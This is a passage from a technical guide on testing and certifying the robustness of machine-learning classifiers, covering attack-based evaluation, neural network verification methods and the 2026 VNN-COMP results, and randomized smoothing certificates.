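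2. **Appoint independent testers.** Developers who have spent months on a defence can easily mistake a faulty attack for a strong scanner. The testers should receive the code, the weights and a script that runs the whole scanner. Without these they lose time: as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recount in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the team that broke the 2018 defences spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them.
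3. **Check the attacks.** The testers first attack a version of the scanner without adversarial training. If their tools fail there too, the tools probably do not work.
4. **Vary the attacks.** They try simple tricks, gradient attacks, attacks without gradients and the kind of change that the company kept out of training. Then they design an attack for this scanner.
5. **Run every altered file that gets through.** Only files that still do their harm count. If a tool breaks most of the files it alters, the testers need a better tool, because a broken file is no evidence that the scanner is robust.

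Testers should count every file that at least one attack got past the scanner. Suppose one attack succeeds on 60 files and another on 50, with 20 files in common. Each result looks acceptable alone, but together the attacks succeed on 90 files. The same applies to repeated runs of an attack with different random starts. If each run has an independent 10% chance of success on a certain file, the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

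A scanner that uses randomness should also be tested on repeated submissions of the same unaltered image. One defence in the study by Tramèr and colleagues misclassified such images 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, an attacker who submitted the same image up to 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting it misclassified at least once.

The company should pass the scanner only if at most 80 of the 1,000 files get through, including any that it misses without alteration. If $\hat p$ is the share of files held and $n$ the number of files, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

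$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With 80 files let through, the scanner stops an estimated 92.0% ± 1.7 points, and the low end of that range is just above the required 90%. A scanner that really let 10% through would let through 80 or fewer only about 2% of the time.

The interval accounts for chance in which files were selected, but not for error from using a weak attack. For the k-winners-take-all network, tested on 10,000 images, the same formula gives 18.5% ± 0.8 points. The better attack lowered the score by 11.1 points, about 15 times the margin.

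Testers also need a stopping rule, or they may quit when the result looks good. They can stop as soon as the 81st file gets through, because the count can only rise. Otherwise they should finish every planned attack, then keep doubling the number of search steps until a doubling adds fewer than five files. If the count goes from 40 to 55 to 68 and the budget runs out, the result is inconclusive, since another doubling could well take the count past 80. After a repair, the company needs to retest the scanner with new malicious files and with attacks redesigned for the changed version.

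### Physical trials for cameras and X-ray machines

To test a camera or an X-ray machine, testers have to put real objects in front of the equipment.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues attacked a road-sign classifier in their 2018 paper *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, photographed it under controlled conditions and filmed it from a moving car. The classifier gave the attackers' chosen wrong answer on 100% of the photographs and 84.8% of the video frames. This is strong evidence that stickers can still fool a classifier as distance and angle change, but the figures apply to one classifier and are weak evidence of how often such attacks would work elsewhere.

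Counting video frames also overstates the size of a trial. Twenty drives with 300 frames each produce 6,000 images, but neighbouring frames are almost identical. If the system makes no wrong decision in 20 independent drives, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 14%. Testers should count decisions instead of frames, because the effect of a few bad frames depends on how the system combines them. A system that takes a majority vote over all frames could still decide correctly with errors in 30% of them, but a single wrong match could open a gate that requires only one matching frame.

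For a face recognition gate, a trial should include different people and cover the conditions and disguises in the threat model. Each person should also approach the gate without a disguise. Otherwise the testers cannot tell whether the disguise or the lighting caused an error.

X-ray machines need different trials because the image shows how strongly materials absorb radiation, so a printed pattern that confuses a camera may barely show up. Testers can pack safe substitutes that resemble prohibited items on an X-ray, and vary their position and the other contents of the bag. They should scan the same bags without the substitutes to measure false alarms. To claim that the machine misses fewer than 1% of the items, testers need about 300 separately packed bags without a miss. If an officer reviews the images, the trial should include the officer, who may spot an item that the software misses.

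## Proving that permitted changes cannot alter the output

Even if an attack fails, a better one might succeed. For some networks and inputs, verification software can rule this out by proving that the network has a stated property over the whole perturbation set.

### The verification query

A verification query consists of a network, an input region and a property that the output must have. For an image classifier, the region is usually every image within a limit $\varepsilon$ of a test image $x$. The property is that the correct class $y$ keeps the highest score:

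$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \min_{i \ne y}\ \big(z_y(x') - z_i(x')\big) > 0$$

A verifier returns one of three results. "Proved" means the property holds for every input in the region. A counterexample is an input in the region that violates the property, and anyone can check it by running the network on it. "Unknown" means the verifier ran out of time or could not compute tight enough bounds.

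A verifier is sound if it returns "proved" only when the property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes return "unknown" even though a proof exists. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that the worst-case running time of complete verifiers grows exponentially with the size of the network.

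### Interval bounds by hand

A network with two inputs is small enough to verify on paper. Let $x_1$ lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and $x_2$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and let

$$h = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad k = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad y = k - h$$

The query is whether $y$ is always above 0.7. Interval bound propagation, or IBP, works out the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity from those of the previous layer:

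- The difference $x_1 - x_2$ is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so $h$ lies in [0.3, 0.7].
- The sum $x_1 + x_2$, and therefore $k$, lies in [1.3, 1.7].
- The output $y$ is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

Since 0.6 is below 0.7, the answer is "unknown". The interval is correct but too wide. $k$ reaches 1.3 only when $x_1$ is 0.9, and $h$ reaches 0.7 only when $x_1$ is 1.1, so $h$ and $k$ can never take these values together. IBP treats $h$ and $k$ as if they could vary independently, and in a deep network this error can build up from layer to layer.

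### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. Both ReLU functions above receive only positive numbers, so they change nothing, and the output simplifies:

$$y = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$$

The true range of $y$ is therefore [0.8, 1.2], which proves that $y$ is always above 0.7.

The calculation is harder when the input $z$ of a ReLU can be negative or positive, because the function then has a bend inside the range. If $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, CROWN encloses the function between two straight lines:

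$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Suppose $x_1$ can now be anything from 0.3 to 1.1, and the query is whether $y$ is always above 0.65. The difference $z = x_1 - x_2$ runs from −0.3 to 0.7, so the upper line gives $h \le 0.7z + 0.21$. The output subtracts $h$, so an upper bound on $h$ gives a lower bound on $y$:

$$y \ge x_1 + x_2 - 0.7(x_1 - x_2) - 0.21 = 0.3x_1 + 1.7x_2 - 0.21 \ge 0.56$$

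The smallest value is 0.56, at $x_1 = 0.3$ and $x_2 = 0.4$. This is much better than the lower bound of 0 that intervals would give, but it is still not enough to prove the property.

When a later layer adds the result of a ReLU rather than subtracting it, the final bound depends on the lower line. Any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for this line gives a correct bound, so software can adjust the slopes step by step to make the final bound as tight as possible.

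### Branch and bound

Branch and bound divides a difficult query into easier ones. In the example, only the ReLU for $h$ is uncertain, so there are two cases:

- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h = x_1 - x_2$ and $y = 2x_2$, which is at least 0.8.
- If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h = 0$ and $y = x_1 + x_2$, which is at least 0.7.

Both values are above 0.65, so the property holds. If the threshold had been 0.75, the second case would have produced a counterexample, since $y$ is 0.7 at $x_1 = 0.3$ and $x_2 = 0.4$.

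A verifier can also divide the input region. In this example, halving the range of $x_1$ raises the linear bound only from 0.56 to 0.60, so dividing at the bend of the ReLU works better. Dividing the input region is often practical for very small networks with a few inputs.

Each uncertain ReLU can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce about a billion. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by computing bounds for each case and dividing it further only if the bounds are too loose. They also process many cases at once on graphics processors.

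### Training networks that verifiers can handle

Adversarial training makes networks harder to attack, but De Palma reports that verifiers cannot certify the resulting networks in a reasonable time. Certified training uses verification bounds to train the network.

Both approaches approximate the worst-case loss, but from opposite sides:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; \max_{x'}\ \text{loss} \;\le\; \text{loss}_{\text{bounds}}$$

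An attack can underestimate the worst-case loss because it may miss the worst input, while bounds can overestimate it because they include combinations of values that cannot occur. In the first example above, suppose $y$ is the lead of the correct class over the only other class, so the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-y})$. An attack can reduce the lead to 0.8, for a loss of 0.371, while the interval bound of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.437. Training on the loss from the interval bound favours weights that give tight intervals, even if other weights would classify unaltered images better.

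Oddly, the loosest bounds have worked best in training. De Palma attributes this to a smoother loss, which is easier to reduce. Interval training is still delicate, and the original version required increasing $\varepsilon$ gradually over hundreds of epochs, according to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*.

Newer methods combine bounds with attacks. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses, which would be 0.404 in the example with equal weights. SABR uses an attack to find a harmful point, then computes intervals only for a small box around it. These losses may be lower than the true worst case, so a low loss does not prove that the network is robust. That is acceptable because a verifier checks the network after training, using tighter bounds and branch and bound.

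De Palma trains each new network using a "teacher", an adversarially trained network of the same design. The new network learns to produce internal values close to the teacher's, even on altered images, while a certified training loss keeps it verifiable. This significantly improved the balance between clean and certified accuracy, and the new networks had much higher certified accuracy than their teachers.

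Progress is hard to measure because each method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and most papers report only one combination of the two. Kaulen and colleagues gave several methods the same tuning budget and searched for the best certified accuracy at each level of clean accuracy. Their settings often beat the published ones, which suggests that researchers had tuned many methods poorly. They also found that recent advances were much smaller than claimed, especially for larger changes to the input. SABR generally did best at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy.

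### Certified accuracy beside robust accuracy

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP, which they describe as state of the art. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

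| Data set and limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

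The undecided images make some comparisons uncertain. At 2/255, the share of images that the standard network classifies correctly under every permitted change lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. For the wide network it lies between 60.3% and 74.6%, so the wide network may be more robust. The 2,994 undecided queries alone took about 35 days of computing time.

At 8/255, the top network in the RobustBench ranking has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The best certified accuracy in the table is less than half that robust accuracy, but it comes from a different network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both measures together and points out that a network's accuracy under attack cannot be lower than its certified accuracy. For the standard network at 8/255, accuracy under a perfect attack would be between 35.5% and 36.8%, so the proofs miss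 very little of its robustness. Most of the gap to the RobustBench leader exists because networks that a verifier can handle are much less accurate to begin with.

These six networks represent one family of methods, so the table does not show the best that certified training can achieve. But a buyer who requires proofs at 8/255 would have to accept a network that, like these, misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The loss of accuracy is much smaller at 2/255.

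### The 2026 verification competition

Verification researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on linear bounds and branch and bound, came first of seven ranked tools in 2025. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 queries about 553 networks. The organisers ran all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each query and no bonus for speed.

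A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and "unknown" earned nothing. The organisers scaled the points so that the best tool on each set of queries scored 100. The main track had 24 sets, with 3,373 queries in total. The table shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that tries one attack and then linear bounds, without branch and bound.

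| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Queries solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 78.2% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 46.0% | 14 |

A "wrong answer" here can be a false proof, a missing counterexample or an invalid one. The tool Agate had 955 wrong answers, and its developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

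α,β-CROWN also won the smaller second track, where it solved all 245 queries. Several organisers entered tools of their own, but they published the result files and scoring scripts, so outsiders can check the ranking.

The second-place tool, Vibecheck, was written largely by Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University developed it over two months. It uses mostly familiar techniques, including linear bounds and branch and bound. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers in the main track. This is encouraging, because a tool that guessed would probably have made some mistakes over thousands of queries, but it does not prove that the program is free of errors.

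The share of queries a verifier can solve depends heavily on the task. These are the winner's results on some of the sets:

| Networks | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Networks from certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
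| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road-sign classifiers with binary weights | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

These shares measure how many queries were solved, not accuracy. Finding a counterexample counts as solving a query, and the researchers who supplied the queries often selected difficult ones. For example, they removed CIFAR-100 images that a basic version of CROWN could verify.

#### Malware classifiers

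The malware set contains three networks with between 102,000 and 1.5 million weights and 50 queries for each. Each input has about 4,000 values. α,β-CROWN solved all 150 queries and SuperSimple solved 149, so the set is too easy to show what branch and bound contributes.

Ladner and colleagues published the results before they had received a description of the set, so it is unclear whether the permitted changes correspond to malware that still works. For the electricity company, the result shows that verifiers can handle classifiers of this size, but it is no evidence that such classifiers withstand real attackers.

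#### Small vision transformers

The two vision transformers have only two and three layers and about 70,000 weights each, and they classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The queries allow changes of just 1/255, yet the winner left more than a third of the queries unsolved. Transformers contain multiplications and other non-linear steps that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU.

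The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In another set, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, for changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. If few ReLU functions are uncertain within the permitted region, the verifier has few cases to check separately.

One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, 77 more than the winner. No other tool contradicted it, but the researchers who made the set had left out images for which a strong attack succeeded, so a false proof would be hard to expose. ACT's transformer result needs independent confirmation, both for this reason and because ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track.

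### Properties beyond small changes

A verifier can check properties other than robustness to small changes, as long as someone can write them as conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. Some of these are more useful for security than a limit on pixel changes.

#### Monotonic security classifiers

The company's specification requires that adding harmless material never makes a file look less suspicious. This is a global property because it must hold for all files, not just those similar to the files in a test set. Chen and colleagues prefer global properties for security because the data in use drift away from the test data, and attackers can choose unusual inputs.

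A monotonicity query compares two inputs that differ in one feature:

$$x_j \le x'_j \ \text{ and } \ x_i = x'_i \ \text{ for all } i \ne j \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F(x) \le F(x')$$

Here $F$ is the suspicion score and $j$ the chosen feature. The verifier has to analyse two copies of the classifier together. The 2026 competition introduced a new file format that can express such queries.

Chen and colleagues illustrate their training method with a detector of websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Mining sites often run many background processes, so adding processes should never lower a site's score. The verifier found that the detector scored a site with one process higher than an otherwise identical site with three. The training software then adjusted the detector, requiring the second site to score at least as high as the first. These steps repeat until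 the verifier finds no violation.

This detector consists of logical rules, which are easier to verify globally than a neural network. A neural network is monotonic in a chosen feature if every weight on the paths from that feature to the output is zero or positive, since ReLU never turns an increase into a decrease. This restriction limits what the network can learn. Networks without it may well violate monotonicity. In the competition's second track, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50 monotonicity queries about collision-avoidance networks, although the queries may not be representative.

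The company also has to choose its features carefully. Appending text to a file cannot reduce the number of suspicious commands in it, but it can reduce the share of the file they make up. Proving that the model's output is monotonic in that share would not stop an attacker from lowering the share.

#### Power-flow limits

Grid operators can use networks to predict good operating settings for a power system quickly, but a prediction may break physical or technical limits. One competition set checks nine such networks. The input is the demand for power, which may vary around a known load, and the queries cover four kinds of limit:

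- Power flowing into and out of each connection point must balance.
- No line may carry more power than it can handle.
- Generators must stay within their minimum and maximum output.
- Voltages must stay within their permitted range.

A second part of each network calculates how far the predicted settings break a limit, and the verifier tries to prove that this amount stays below a tolerance. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 queries, found counterexamples to six and left one unsolved. A simple gradient attack would have missed all six, because the queries had been adjusted when the set was made so that this attack found no violations.

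The proofs have two weaknesses for an operator. Ladner and colleagues include a note from the set's developers that the permitted changes in demand do not exactly match physical laws. The queries also allow small violations, so an operator would have to decide whether that tolerance is acceptable on a real grid.

#### Controllers in a closed loop

A controller's output affects its next input. If a network steers a drone, each command changes the drone's position and speed, which the network then uses for the next command. Proving that each command is reasonable on its own does not prove that the drone stays on course.

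One approach computes all the states the system could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. The computed set is slightly too wide at every step, and the excess compounds. If each step makes the set 10% too wide, after 50 steps it is about 117 times as wide as it should be.

Another approach needs a proof for only one step. Engineers look for a Lyapunov function $V$, a measure of how far the system is from its target, and prove that it falls at every step:

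$$V(\text{next state}) < V(\text{state}) \quad \text{for every state with } c_1 < V(\text{state}) < c_2$$

For a system that moves from $x$ to $0.8x$ at every step, the function $V = x^2$ works because each step reduces it to 64% of its previous value. If the verifier proves such a decrease throughout the region between $c_1$ and $c_2$, repeated steps there bring the system closer to its target.

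α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 80 queries in a competition set about a drone controller, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. The set represents the equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate a two-dimensional drone. The proofs therefore apply to that network, and engineers would still have to show how much a real drone can deviate from it.

### What a proof leaves out

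#### Changes outside the region

A proof for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value does not cover a sticker, a different camera angle or a picture shifted by one pixel. For files, even defining the permitted changes is hard. Suppose the company's scanner reads 1,536 bytes of each file, as Magika does. There are more than $10^{214}$ ways to change exactly 50 of those bytes, and only some of the resulting files still work. If the company allowed every byte to vary freely, the permitted files would include both harmless and malicious ones, and no useful scanner could give them all the same output.

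The company should therefore prove the requirement on added content if it can, and test the 50-byte requirement with attacks.

Proofs about test inputs also do not automatically apply to new ones. The company could run a verifier on every incoming file, but at 100 seconds per file it would need about 116 machines to keep up with 100,000 files a day. Even then, if the scanner classifies a malicious file as harmless, the verifier may prove that no small change alters that wrong answer. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it counts only correct answers, but nobody yet knows the correct answer for a new file.

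#### Errors in the specification

A mistake in the query can produce a valid proof of the wrong property. Many image networks first divide each pixel value by a fixed number, such as 0.25. If an engineer applies a limit of 8/255 to the rescaled values, the proof covers changes of only 2/255 in the original image.

The network in the query may also differ from the one in use. One competition set concerns networks that look up records in databases. Verifiers do not handle the original design well because it chooses between several small networks, so the set's developers trained a single larger network to replace them. A proof about the larger network does not apply to the original design.

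For a security system, the query should cover as much of the processing as possible, including resizing, rescaling and the alarm threshold. Engineers should also try a few queries with known answers. If a verifier "proves" a property that a test has already shown to be false, either the query or the verifier is faulty.

#### Rounding

Verification methods usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0 instead of 1. If the computer subtracts first, the result is 1. Two machines that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore produce slightly different scores, and near a decision boundary this can change the predicted class.

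Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so an input slightly outside the permitted region could count as one even if another tool had correctly proved the property inside the region. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly inside the region, and they ran the network on each one with fixed reference software. If the output fell short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample did not count as evidence against another tool's proof.

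This rule seems to have affected the results for an adaptive cruise control, where α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 34 of 50 queries, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each submitted counterexamples to 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one query received both a proof and a counterexample. The organisers penalised none of the tools, so the counterexample was probably one of these borderline cases.

A company can reduce the risk by requiring proof that the correct class outscores every other class by more than any plausible rounding error. Some verifiers also account for rounding in their own calculations. PyRAT's developers say it does this on ordinary processors, but they do not claim the same for graphics processors.

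#### Faults in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs and can contain bugs. A false proof is more dangerous than a false counterexample, because nobody can check a proof by running the network. Two competition sets test for false proofs. The first contains 100 small networks built from logic puzzles with known answers, and four tools solved all of them correctly. In the second, some queries have deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on this second set, and NeuralSAT received eight.

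On most other queries, the organisers do not know the right answer, so they can penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's score if more than 93.75% of the guesses are right. SobolBox, for example, reports a property as proved when an extensive search finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, but the competition still credited the tool with 204 proofs. A high score is therefore not enough to show that a tool's proofs are valid.

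Running a second verifier helps if the two tools share little code. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN would be a poor pair because both use the same software library to compute their bounds. A stronger safeguard would be a verifier that writes out each step of its proof for a much simpler program to check. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require such proofs, but describe this as a longer-term goal.

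## Certifying predictions by adding random noise

Verifiers have to analyse every layer of a network, which is impractical for many large networks. Randomized smoothing only needs to run the network on noisy copies of an input and take a vote among the predictions. The result can prove that small changes to the input cannot alter the winning prediction. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the guarantee that most later work builds on. They applied it to ImageNet, where no other certified defence had been shown to be feasible at the time.

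### From votes to a certified radius

The procedure has four steps:

1. The software makes 100 copies of the input and adds an independent random number to every value in each copy. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The network classifies the copies, and the most frequent class becomes the candidate.
2. The network classifies a larger set of fresh copies, and the software counts the votes for the candidate. Reusing the votes that picked the candidate would bias the count in its favour.
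3. From this count, the software computes a lower bound $p$ on the candidate's true share of the votes, using the binomial distribution. The bound is wrong with a probability of at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If $p$ is at most one half, the software abstains. Otherwise it returns the candidate with the certified ℓ2 radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than $z$ standard deviations above the mean, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

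Suppose 990 of 1,000 copies receive the same class. With α at 0.001, the lower bound on the true share is about 0.976, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.976)$ is about 1.98. If σ is 0.5, the certified radius is 0.99. Using the observed 99% would give 1.16, but the true share may be lower than the observed one. With only 540 votes, the lower bound would be about 0.49, so the software would abstain.

A radius of 1.0 covers a change of 8 levels in 1,000 pixels, for example, as Cohen and colleagues note.

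The guarantee applies to the majority vote. A single run of the underlying network may still be easy to fool, so a company that certifies the vote must also use the vote in operation. The certificate is still useful if an attacker has already altered the input. If the attacker moved the image by less than 0.99, the original lies within the certified radius of the altered image, so the vote would have given both the same class.

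### Why the theorem holds

The theorem assumes nothing about the network except its vote shares, so the proof considers the worst network that could have produced them.

Suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance $r$. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it but still overlaps the old cloud. In the worst case, the network misclassifies a share $1-p$ of the old cloud, and these errors lie where they cover the most of the new cloud. This is where the new cloud is densest relative to the old one, as far as possible in the direction of the move. The worst-case decision boundary is therefore a plane perpendicular to the move, at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original input.

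The move brings the input closer to this plane by $r$, and the candidate's share of the votes falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is above one half exactly when $r$ is less than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. In the example, a move of 0.5 leaves the candidate with at least 84% of the votes, and a move of 0.99 could reduce its share to 50%.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because a network with a flat decision boundary could have the same vote shares and fail just beyond that radius. A real network may withstand larger changes, but proving this would require knowing more about the network than its votes.

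### What the votes cost

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. If all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, which approaches 1 slowly. With α at 0.001, the largest possible radii are:

| Copies, all in agreement | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |

Reaching a radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 copies. Lowering the error probability α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius for 100,000 unanimous votes only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. The lower α is worth using in a system that makes 100,000 decisions a day, because an α of 0.001 allows an average of up to 100 invalid certificates a day.

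Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on one graphics card. At that speed, certifying 100,000 images a day would require about 127 such cards.

Taking the vote without computing a radius takes far less computing time. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the software abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

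An attacker can also cause abstentions by altering an input until the vote is nearly tied. If the system lets undecided inputs through, the attack succeeds. If it sends them to staff, the attacker can overload the staff.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

Noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 128 brightness levels, and an ordinary network does poorly on such images. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images. They measured these certified accuracies on 500 ImageNet photographs, choosing the best σ for each radius:

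| ℓ2 radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, so clean accuracy falls.

Denoised smoothing avoids retraining the classifier. A separate network removes the noise from each copy of the image before an ordinary classifier processes it. The theorem still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together form one network. The denoiser is now usually a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use.

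Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, report both approaches on ImageNet with σ = 0.5:

| ℓ2 radius | Trained on noisy images | Denoised first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 55.2% |
| 0.50 | 47.6% | 51.6% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | 48.2% |

The comparison slightly favours denoising because it used a larger classifier and 10,000 copies of each image instead of 2,000. Denoising also takes more computation because a diffusion model has to run on every copy.

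As with verification, a certified answer can still be wrong. At a radius of 0.5, the denoised system certified an answer for 68.4% of the images but a correct answer for only 51.6%, so about one in four certified answers was wrong.

Smoothing compares well with deterministic proofs on large images. At a radius of 0.14, the noise-trained network reached 56.1% certified accuracy, while the best deterministic result that Zargarbashi and colleagues list is 41.2%. But the deterministic method needs only one run of its network, and its proof has no probability of error.

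### Fitting the noise to the input

Some images remain recognisable under heavy noise and others do not, so no single σ suits them all. But if σ is chosen separately for each input, an attacker's change to the input could also change σ. The proof would then fail, because it requires the noise around the original and changed inputs to have the same width.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the guarantee still holds if σ stays constant within the certified region. In their system, one smoothed network chooses σ and certifies a radius within which that choice cannot change. A second smoothed network uses that σ to classify the input and certifies a radius for the class. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the error probabilities add up. For example, if the choice of σ is certified to a radius of 0.8 and the class to 1.1, the final radius is 0.8.

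This requires about 60% more computation. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 15.6% higher than with earlier input-dependent methods at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% higher at 0.75. These are relative gains, so a 20% gain would raise a score of 40% to 48%. Some of the earlier methods stored a noise level for each region as inputs arrived, so their answers depended on earlier inputs.

The noise can also differ between parts of an image. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to adapt existing guarantees to such noise. Suppose the ordinary radius is 1.0, and the noise is then halved in the centre of the image and doubled in the background. The proof now covers changes of up to 0.5 in the centre or 2.0 in the background. An attacker who can change any part of the image can choose the centre, so the larger limit helps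 only if the threat model restricts the attacker to the background.

### Faster certificates

Some methods save time by stopping the vote early or using fewer copies for easy inputs. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods on CIFAR-10, and they needed averages of 5,883 and 7,281 copies instead of 10,000.

Much larger reductions in computation require an approximation. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) run the network once and estimate how noise would affect its scores by treating most of the network as linear near the input. They then draw samples from the estimated distribution of class probabilities, which takes much less computation than running the network again. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4, without training on noisy images.

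Lin and colleagues argue theoretically that their certificates are valid, but the certificates rely on a linear approximation derived for small noise. Noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves an ImageNet photograph by an ℓ2 distance of about 194. If the approximation is poor at that distance, drawing more samples won't correct it, because more samples reduce only the sampling error. Before relying on the certified radii, a buyer should compare them with those from ordinary smoothing on the same inputs.

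### Certificates that hold on average

Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of the votes with a test that they calibrate in advance. They run the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled inputs, then set a score threshold so that the test rarely approves an input that would fail the full certificate. For each new input, the software adds noise once and approves the prediction if the network's score exceeds the threshold. A vote of 50 noisy copies still determines the class, so each decision takes 51 runs of the network instead of 2,000.

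With an error limit of 5%, certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 56.1% to 48.5% at a radius of 0.14, and from 47.6% to 28.0% at 0.5. The loss grows because the calibration has to allow for what an attacker could do to the score. At σ = 0.5, the permitted rate of false approvals during calibration is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - \frac{r}{0.5}\right)$$

The highest false-approval rate allowed is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. Showing a rate as low as 0.08% takes about 1,200 calibration inputs, even if none is falsely approved. This version had too few to certify anything at 0.75.

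An ordinary smoothing certificate applies to one particular input, whatever its class and wherever it came from. The cheaper certificate guarantees only that

$$\Pr[\text{a permitted change alters the answer and the software approves it}] \le 5\%$$

where the probability is an average over future inputs, calibration sets and random noise. The user gives up several things:

- An approved prediction has no guarantee of its own.
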